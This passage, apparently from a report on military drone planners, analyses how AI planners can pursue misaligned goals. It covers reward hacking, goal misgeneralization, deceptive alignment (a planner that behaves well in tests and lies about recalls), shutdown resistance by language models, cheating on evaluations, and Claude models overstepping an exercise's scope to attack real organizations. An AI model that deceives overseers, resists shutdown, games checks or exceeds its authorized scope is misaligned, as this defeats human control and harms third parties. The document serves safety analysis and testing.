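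*Swarm Engineering*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society, states that engineers have no reliable way to guarantee a swarm's behavior by directing its individual drones. They can still prove some things about a group by using a less detailed model. If the model records only which of four tasks each drone has and whether its battery is above 20%, six drones have 8⁶, or about 262,000, combinations. A model checker can search these in minutes, even if the model also records which drone holds the relay post. It can then prove that two drones never hold the post at once, provided that radio messages arrive instantly. It cannot detect the 200-second gap, because the model doesn't include distances.

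## What it would mean for a planner to have a misaligned goal

A drone that stays out after a recall may have a typo in its code, or it may be pursuing something its commander never asked for. These problems need different fixes, but people often confuse four of them: a fault in the code, a badly chosen objective, a learned goal that differs from the objective, and strategic pursuit of such a goal against the overseers' wishes.

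### Four different failures

Suppose an engineer types 2 instead of 20 in the battery line of the search mission's tree. The drones keep searching with their batteries far below 20%, and some of them crash. This is a fault in the code, like the battery fault in Ingrand's tree. The software has no goal of crashing the drones, so if a tailwind carried one home in time, no rule in the tree would prevent that.

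A badly chosen objective produces bad behavior even when the code works. Suppose a trainer gives one point for each newly searched cell, and the simulator counts a cell as searched when a drone enters it. Four cells meet at each inner corner of the grid, so a tight circle around a corner earns four points within seconds. Nine such circles earn the points for all 36 cells, although the drones have looked at almost none of the ground. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences. Exploiting the mismatch is called reward hacking. The paper describes a policy that people tried to train to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people scoring it.

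A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the jammer in the simulator always stands beside a road, following roads earns as many points as looking for jammers, and training may produce either habit. When the enemy hides a real jammer in a wood, drones that learned to follow roads will efficiently search every road in the square instead of the wood. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it meets doors of another colour, such as blue.

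This is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition in which the policy still has the abilities that the intended task requires, but its behavior fits some other goal. A policy that circles over one spot because snow disrupts it doesn't meet this definition, because it has stopped working.

Strategic pursuit requires much more of the planner. It would need a goal that extends beyond the current test, a model of how its overseers react, and some way to distinguish a test from a mission. Suppose its learned goal is unbroken radio contact, and it can predict that engineers will retrain it if it keeps the relay in place after a recall. It sends the relay home in every test. When a recall arrives on a real mission, it keeps the relay in place and reports that no recall arrived. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment,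 meaning that the system satisfies the training objective only as a means to a different goal. Ngo and colleagues use the term situational awareness for a system's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its overseers when choosing actions.

A better reward would stop the drones from circling corners, but they would still follow roads without more varied training. Ordinary tests offer little protection against a planner that pursues a misaligned goal strategically, because it behaves well whenever it detects a test.

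### What counts as having a goal

People may say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm. Whether any software literally has goals depends on what a goal is.

One influential answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), whose *True Believers* compares three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as when someone reads the dial of an alarm clock and expects it to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act to get what it desires. According to Dennett, anything whose behavior this stance predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it desires to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

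Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case of a system with beliefs and desires. It might have half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but the same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about heat. A behavior tree is a richer case. An engineer who can read the tree needs only the design stance, which predicts a system from how it is designed to work. An enemy watching from outside could use the intentional stance, predicting the drones' behavior by assuming that they want to search the square and get home before their batteries run out. Dennett holds that the success of such predictions is an objective fact, even if a cleverer observer could predict the drones without the intentional stance. The tree therefore has goals in a thin sense. Nobody can follow a large neural network's calculation by reading its numbers, so the intentional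 stance may be the only practical way to predict what it will do.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors. Its desire for food therefore explains something that the chemistry does not explain. In the search mission's tree, one line accounts for every flight home on a low battery, so a desire to get home would add nothing to the explanation. A network might pass the test if it brought drones home in many ways that shared no single mechanism.

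*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The method starts with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. For each level of success, it builds a model that behaves as randomly as possible while still achieving that level. Goal-directedness is how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the system's actions than chance does.

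In their example, a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A model that gives each option 50% averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

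A thermostat that always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one also scores 0.69 for keeping the room at the set temperature. A tree or network that always chooses correctly between searching and returning gets the same score. The measure depends only on behavior, so it cannot distinguish a script from a network that acts the same way.

Suppose testers send 100 recalls, and the relay drone stays at its post after 80 of them. It scores 0.19 both for the goal of keeping the post occupied and for the goal of coming home, because the formula gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest marking consistent failure with a minus sign. Other limits are harder to fix. If the testers never record radio contact, a drone that steers toward it may seem to have no goal. The score also applies only to the conditions they observed, so a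 planner that obeys in every test will look obedient even if it would disobey under other conditions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and conclude that a score shows only how well a particular model fits the system. Similarly, a drone that stays at the relay post might be steering toward radio contact or toward a point on the map. Engineers can still narrow the possibilities by experiment. If they move the commander's radio so that the post no longer provides a link, a drone that steers toward contact should leave.

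*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on a related kind of experiment. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will go on using it as before, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently had they known about the change. The paper treats most learned policies the same way. A frozen policy doesn't adapt, but training in the changed world would have produced a different one. By this standard, neither a behavior tree nor a frozen network is an agent by itself in flight. Both owe any goal-directedness to the process that made them, though the tree's designers can at least explain what they were trying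 to achieve.

Hubinger and colleagues instead call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although its designer did. A thermostat and a plain behavior tree likewise have no goal in this sense, however effective they are. A neural network may have one. Most image classifiers do not search, but a network could learn to predict the results of several plans and choose the best.

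Finding such a goal inside a network is difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. These were toy networks, and better tools might succeed, but the result illustrates that networks can store the same goal in many different ways.

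A planner's behavior is enough to establish that it has a misaligned goal. If a relay drone won't return, whether its software ran a search makes little difference to the commander. How the planner works matters more for predicting how far it will go in pursuing that goal, since a planner that searches can find actions that nobody wrote down or rewarded.

### Whether a scripted planner can have a misaligned goal

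Defenders of scripts can argue that such planners are immune to misaligned goals, from three premises:

1. People wrote every branch of the tree.
2. Nothing in the tree selects an action by its predicted outcome.
3. No rule changes during the mission.

If people wrote every branch of the tree, training cannot have put a goal in it by accident. If the planner does not predict outcomes, it cannot discover new means to an end. If its rules stay the same during flight, it cannot acquire a goal then. This argument is persuasive for the search mission's six-line tree, although that tree can still contain faults. Many practical trees have additional parts that can make one of these premises false.

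Suppose the tree calls an **optimizing task allocator**, a program that compares every possible assignment of drones to tasks and picks the one that should finish the most cells in the next ten minutes. One drone has to be the relay, and using the drone with the weakest battery slows the search least. The allocator therefore picks a drone with 22% of its charge left, replaces it minutes later, and again picks the weakest drone available. During each handover, the group has no relay. This happens wherever the drones are, because the program chooses assignments that finish more cells even when they interrupt the relay.

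The second premise is false here. The planner has a misaligned goal even by Hubinger and colleagues' strict standard, since planning algorithms are optimizers. But the cause is a badly chosen objective that people can read and correct. DARPA's RISE system and the LAEI mothership also choose assignments by a score, so scripted planners other than trees can have this problem too.

**A tree with a learned leaf.** Suppose a neural network replaces the search action in line 5. Nobody wrote its behavior, so the first premise is false, and the leaf may follow roads instead of looking for jammers. The tree limits the damage, because it stops ticking the leaf once a recall arrives or the battery falls to 20%. However, the tree relies on the result the leaf returns and cannot correct a false one. If the leaf returns success after following the only road in a cell, the drones will cross off that cell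 and never search the wood where the jammer is.

**A tree with a planted rule.** Suppose an insider adds a line to the tree that makes the drones ignore recalls after a certain date. All three premises of the argument remain true, yet the drones disobey the commander. The argument also assumes that whoever wrote a branch was entitled to write it. The planted rule serves the insider's goal, and the tree only carries it out. A reviewer can find the line by reading the tree, and a model checker can find it if the model includes the date.

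An insider could also write a rule that makes the drones behave well during tests. To an outside observer, the planner would appear to be pursuing a goal strategically, but the insider would have devised the strategy.

### The rogue-drone story

A story from 2023 shows how easily people confuse these cases. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that learned in simulation to attack surface-to-air missile sites. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, he said the drone earned points for destroying the sites, but its human operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When trainers deducted points for that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send refusals.

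The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that he still called it a "plausible outcome" and that the origin of the thought experiment is unknown. The story is therefore evidence only of what a test officer considered possible.

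A scripted planner would attack its own operator only if its code contained a line ordering the attack. An optimizing allocator could choose the attack without such a line, but only if its list of targets included the operator and its model predicted that the operator's death would end the refusals. Engineers would have to put both into the program.

A learned policy could learn to kill its operator by trial and error. Suppose a drone has time to attack ten missile sites worth one point each, the operator forbids attacks on three of them, and killing the operator takes as long as attacking one site. An obedient drone earns seven points, while one that kills the operator first earns nine. Training would reinforce killing the operator even if the policy didn't understand what an operator is.

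But killing the operator helps the drone only if the simulator represents the operator as an object the drone can hit, and if silence counts as permission. If the drone needs a "yes" before each shot, killing the operator leaves it with no points. A simulator can also handle refusals as a rule in the code, with no operator on the map. The attack on the tower would need the same conditions, and it shows how penalizing one way of avoiding refusals can leave another available.

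Hamilton's drone had a badly chosen objective, one of the four failures. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that surprising behavior in reinforcement learning tends to come from an agent taking its instructions literally or finding a loophole in its reward, and rarely from an agent understanding its situation and turning on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it would lose.

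A language-model planner would not need thousands of attempts, because it has already learned from human writing what operators and radio towers do. It would need a tool that can cause the harm, and it would have to put the task above the refusal. In the nearest real parallel, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room with a shutdown button. When it saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for instance by changing the program code.

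A model may resist shutdown to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier, purely virtual test by Palisade. It traced the resistance to the model's mistaken attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt gave shutdown priority, which looks more like the result of a badly stated objective than a strategy against the overseers. In simulated trials of the robot, however, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

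Resistance to shutdown also varies widely between models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a single model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance in one study of thirteen models. One planner's results on such tests are therefore weak evidence about a planner built on a different model.

### Misaligned with whom

Hubinger and colleagues define alignment relative to the goal the programmers intended. In a military system, the programmers may work for a contractor and have no authority over the mission. The people and rules that do have authority can also conflict with each other.

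Suppose the operator of the search mission sees the jammer being driven over the boundary and orders a drone to follow it. A planner that obeys is aligned with the operator but not with the commander who set the boundary. If the commander drew that boundary across a neutral country's airspace, against government policy, a planner that follows the commander's order perfectly is misaligned with the government. If the government orders something unlawful, no planner can satisfy both the government and the law.

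A claim that a planner is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it names the person or rule the planner is aligned with. The specification must state whose instruction takes priority for each decision. In the search mission, the commander might keep control of the boundary and the recall and let the operator choose the order of the cells. Without such a ranking, engineers may mistake a dispute between two officers for a software defect, or a software defect for a dispute.

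### Goals that no single drone holds

A group can behave as though it had a goal that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites. It may make no sense to say one termite is trying to build a mound, but that goal predicts the colony's behavior well.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalizes this idea mathematically. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The paper's example is the actor and critic of reinforcement learning. The pair works directly toward the true reward, although neither the actor, which follows the critic's ratings, nor the critic does so alone.

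A group can behave badly even when each member behaves well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems built from models trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The multi-agent systems did better on business goals but worse on ethical criteria. Nobody had established that the individual models were perfectly aligned, so part of the problem may have come from them.

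Group goals are also hard to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations become intractable once agents respond to one another, and they recommend observing whole groups in simulation.

Plain scripts can produce the same effect. Suppose each drone in the search mission also has a rule to release a cell to a drone with a better radio link if its own link there becomes too weak. The rule makes sense for a single drone because it keeps that drone in contact. But links are weakest near the jammer, so every drone that enters a nearby cell leaves before its sensor can locate the jammer. The group therefore searches everywhere except the area around the jammer, even if the enemy moves it.

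An observer could predict this group's behavior well by assuming that it wants to avoid finding the jammer, although no drone has a rule for avoiding it. All three premises about scripted planners hold, because people wrote every branch, the planner does not predict outcomes, and no rule changes in flight. A planner that meets these premises cannot invent new means to an unintended end, but a group can still reliably reach such an end by following the rules people gave it.

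## Learned policies that competently pursue the wrong goal

Unlike a script, a learned policy can acquire a goal that nobody wrote down, even if its reward function is correct. If two goals lead to the same behavior in every training run, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the policy learns.

### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes two conditions that make this failure possible. Training must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that work in new places, and there must be a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal the network learns more easily. A proxy is often easier to learn because it gives more frequent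 feedback. In the search mission, a simulated drone constantly comes across roads but finds the jammer at most once per run.

A policy can pass training while pursuing a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for nearly optimal policies, with the return of each run scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training runs in which the two goals call for different behavior, and let ε be the shortfall in average return at which training stops. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass. With α at 1%, it loses at most 0.01 on average, which a trainer could easily mistake for ordinary imperfection.

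### Coins, keys and a misleading partner

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching it. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

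Running to the right and running to the end wall would both explain this behavior, so the researchers made the wall permeable to tell these goals apart. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to standing at the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though the training reward was correct.

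In another experiment, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen.

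Shah and colleagues found this problem in an existing system that nobody had designed to fail. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, while a partner that knew the order led the way. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the negative rewards it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map.

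Most of the other known cases come from experiments built to produce them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show goal misgeneralization can happen but give little information about how often it does.

### Newer evidence from mazes, robot arms and teams

More recent work asks whether unintended goals are consistent or only accidents of one test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first over 100 runs per pair. They gave every object a score s for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

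P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A difference of 2 between the scores, for example, means the agent chooses A about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences, although their training had not required any.

It is harder to guess which feature an agent will prefer. Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young can predict many such preferences from an agent's training history, but they have tested their method only in mazes, with one type of network and one training algorithm.

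Robot arms show a similar failure, both in simulation and on real hardware. Their policies imitate recorded demonstrations instead of learning to increase a reward, but the recordings can be just as ambiguous. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of their training data. The researchers also trained a policy for a real arm on one instruction filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at position A, the arm carried out the first. The camera position had always identified the task in training, so the policy could ignore the instruction.

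*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, October 2026) applies this kind of crossed test to seven models and counts how often each attempts the task that matches the camera position instead of the instruction. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models would follow instructions. One of the smallest models never made this error, while a variant built on the vision-language model with the best general benchmark scores often did. The researchers also added a training step that makes visual cues a less stable guide to the task, which often eliminated the error.

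A drone policy could learn to ignore an order in the same way. If every recall in training came late in the run, when batteries were low, the policy might learn to ignore the radio and return whenever batteries were low. Testers could check for this with a crossed test, sending a recall while the batteries were full.

In teams, agents may also learn to pursue cooperation as a proxy for the intended goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) tested agents that could pursue goals alone or with a partner. When the goals did not overlap, all of the trained agents still pursued joint goals to some degree, although this was futile. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time. Inadequate training could explain part of this result, so it is weaker evidence than the moved-coin result. In the search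 mission, the equivalent would be a relay drone that keeps waiting for a replacement after the rest of the group has crashed.

### A policy that patrols roads

None of these experiments used a drone group, but the search mission can illustrate how the failure would look in one. Suppose roads cross 12 of the 36 cells, and the simulator put the jammer in one of those 12 in every training run. Five drones search while the sixth relays, and each search of a cell takes two minutes. Ignoring travel time, the group can search all the road cells in three rounds, or six minutes, and the whole square in eight rounds, or 16 minutes. In training, a policy that starts with the roads therefore always finds the jammer within six minutes, which ends the run.

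Starting with the roads is sensible, and a human commander with the same experience would do it too. The trouble begins in the seventh minute. No training run in which the drones started with the roads lasted that long, so training has not determined what such a policy does next. Three policies with identical training scores could behave very differently:

| What the policy learned | Jammer in a road cell | Jammer elsewhere | After six minutes without a find |
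|---|---|---|---|
| Find the jammer, roads first | Finds it | Finds it within 16 minutes | Searches the other 24 cells |
| Patrol the roads | Finds it | Never finds it | Patrols the roads again in good order |
| Skills that work only in familiar situations | Finds it | Finds it only by luck | Circles, drifts or gets stuck |

The road patrol is competent. Its drones divide the roads among themselves without overlap, replace the relay in time and turn back at 20% battery. For a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely it was that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than acting incompetently. They compared the probability of the agent's path if it were heading for some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary policy. An agent that went to the place where its goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck.

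Thousands more tests in the same simulator would not expose the road patrol, because the jammer would always be near a road. Testers have to put the jammer in the other 24 cells, let each run last well over 16 minutes, and record where the drones fly. If they placed it at random anywhere in the square, the road patrol would find it in a third of the runs and could be mistaken for a mediocre searcher. The CoinRun researchers dealt with this problem by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

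A second test should move the roads and leave everything else in place. If the drones follow the roads to their new positions, they are not flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence of a wrong goal would be especially strong if a drone detected the jammer's signal coming from a wood but kept following the road.

Both tests require someone to suspect that the policy has learned to follow roads. Without that suspicion, a trainer can still search for runs with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy achieved. A policy that only patrols roads has high regret when a jammer is in a wood, because a good search would have found it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this idea in three maze games. When training levels were drawn at random, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the proxy from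 the intended goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. In one of the two harder games, every version of training that favored high-regret levels taught agents the intended goal with 1%.

This method did poorly in the keys-and-chests game when the software had to use experience to estimate the best possible return. It also cannot select a level that the simulator never produces, so the software that draws the maps must be able to put a jammer in a wood.

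Retraining the policy on such maps may not remove the preference for roads. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that played no part in the second. A vendor that retrains a road patrol should therefore test whether the drones still favor roads, as well as whether they now find jammers in woods.

### Planning inside Sokoban networks

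A policy that patrols roads may have learned only a habit of following a road when it sees one. A policy that plans would be harder to contain, because it could reach its goal in ways that were never rewarded in training. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that a network can learn to plan without a built-in planning method.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game by trial and error. They also trained probes, which are simple formulas meant to read information from a network's internal values. One probe predicted at least 90% of the box movements 50 steps ahead.

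The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. When the researchers made it wait six steps first, about 75% of this early circling disappeared. The circling seems to have given the network time to improve its plan.

A probe might read a plan that has no effect on what the agent does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this by changing the plan inside a similar network. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. In both sets, they altered the network's internal values to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along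 the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in no more than 34% of cases.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method. Parts of the network mark the squares where a box will move in a given direction. The network's connections extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces a negative value that travels back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored values from the 59 channels that hold these paths cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

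The researchers describe the network as a learned optimizer of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. They also found that its objective differs slightly from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, but the values the network assigns to paths do not reflect their length. The network prefers short paths because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this difference, the researchers made the agent take the longer of two routes. The mismatch was harmless, but ordinary play was unlikely to reveal it.

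How far this carries over to drones is uncertain. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, which follows fixed rules. The network has an internal grid that matches the squares of the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. A drone, by contrast, searches for a hidden jammer in changing wind alongside five other drones, and its network is often simpler. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Engineers could apply the same methods to a drone policy, for example by training a probe to predict which cell each drone will search next and then altering that prediction inside the network.

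### How much room a policy has for strategy

Hiding its preference for roads would be much harder for a policy than planning a route, because it would have to recognize tests and predict how its overseers would react. A typical drone policy has little opportunity to learn either skill, since its inputs are positions, battery levels and short messages, and its simulator doesn't include the engineers who oversee it. Each run ends within minutes and the next starts afresh, so a drone gets no reward within a run for avoiding later retraining.

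The experiments fit this argument. The CoinRun agents ran past coins in plain view, and the agent with the misleading partner kept following that partner while losing points. Policies like these do nothing to evade testing, so they fail the first test in which the two goals require different actions, though testers may not think of that test.

The networks' small size is a weaker argument. The Sokoban network has about as many parameters as the largest controllers that Hobbs and colleagues call typical, and it plans dozens of steps ahead. A drone policy of that size has no information about its overseers mainly because its training included no overseers, and developers have reasons to change that training.

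One reason is that larger policies can interpret more kinds of instruction. The robot-arm policies that Gerigk and colleagues tested start from models already trained on images and text, so they may encode some knowledge of people before robot training begins.

Longer missions also weaken the limits, because they lead to situations that short training runs leave out. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step runs to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields for protection, which was useful because monsters were almost always present. In 200-step runs, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained in 100-step runs did not. Trainers who want good behavior over long missions must also discount later rewards less. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of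 its value, so training can reinforce a sacrifice now for a gain much later.

A learned commander extends this reach because each of its decisions can cover many steps of flight. If it also takes orders, the simulator must include someone who gives them. Suppose a simulated officer checks the map two minutes into each run and ends the run if every searcher is over a road. If the jammers still always stand near roads, training will reinforce sending one drone over the woods for two minutes and then bringing it back to the roads.

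A real officer who checked at the same moment would see what looked like a proper search. The policy would have learned by trial and error to pass the inspection, without any concept of an officer. Checks at random times would make this behavior less useful, but the trainers would first have to notice that their simulated officer was predictable.

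## Unintended aims in language-model planners

Unlike most drone policies, a language model is trained on text about how people oversee machines, including commanders, recall orders, acceptance tests and engineers who replace faulty software. A planner built on it can therefore draw inferences about its overseers as early as its first mission.

### What the model brings with it

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to continue a vast amount of human text, and developers then reward the answers and actions they want. Both stages can leave the model with habits that military customers did not ask for.

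Some of a language model's unintended behavior may come from the text it was trained on. In tests, earlier Claude models threatened people with blackmail. Anthropic, their developer, traced this to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave this way.

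Models also take shortcuts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The rate depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan measured how often 20 models took a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended, and the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the French-language article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. In the search mission, a shortcut might be marking a cell as searched after a drone has only clipped its corner. Planners from two vendors could have identical tools and prompts but take such shortcuts at very different rates because they use different models.

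A language model's knowledge of people makes such habits harder to test for. The road patrol described earlier could learn to pass an inspection only through many rewarded runs. A language model could infer from one line in its prompt, such as "acceptance test, range 4", that engineers are watching and will reject a planner that ignores recalls. The model may not act on that inference, but it could do so even before anyone has trained it to fly drones. Developers are also moving general models toward this work. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026 for task orchestration and multi-robot collaboration.

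### Attacks on real systems during exercises

The most detailed evidence of how these models treat the limits of a task comes from hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines seven runs by four Claude models. In each, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and attacked real organizations.

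Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It reached the internet at its 30th action, and by about its 70th it had decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the exercise's target to install. Much later, it managed to publish the package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning generally described its surroundings as a simulation.

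To test whether the model could have recognized evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation. They classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Researchers also replayed the point just before it committed to the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of the replays. Adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

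Reminders became less effective within a few turns. Researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came last in its prompt, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and in 40% when three turns did.

This result is relevant to drones because a recall is also a short message that interrupts a long activity. If three rounds of position reports and commands followed the recall before the drones had turned, a planner with the same weakness could continue searching even though the order was still in its prompt. Engineers could reduce the risk by repeating the recall at the end of every prompt until all six drones have landed.

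Another incident suggests an easy improvement. An internal Anthropic model lost its target machine when the exercise shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into neighboring systems belonging to unrelated organizations. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Researchers then changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In replays from the point where it found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. A drone planner needs a similar option. If the enemy has driven the jammer out of the square, the planner can't find it inside the boundary, and without a permitted way to report failure, the planner has a reason to look outside.

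Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that a company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. A drone planner could make the same error with two similar convoys or two villages with the same name, so its orders would have to state which targets the commander has authorized.

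Much of the hacking would not carry over to drone planners. The models ran without the safeguards on released products, were told to attack something, and could run almost any command on a computer. A search planner may have only a dozen permitted commands, none of which can open an email account. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. A military planner falls between these cases because it may be ordered to attack but has few tools.

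The risk remains even though drone missions are shorter. Mythos 5 chose its plan within about 70 actions. A drone planner makes 70 decisions in three and a half minutes at three seconds per decision, roughly the slowest median that Ramos Silva and Burke measured for models in data centers.

### Harm the model had acknowledged

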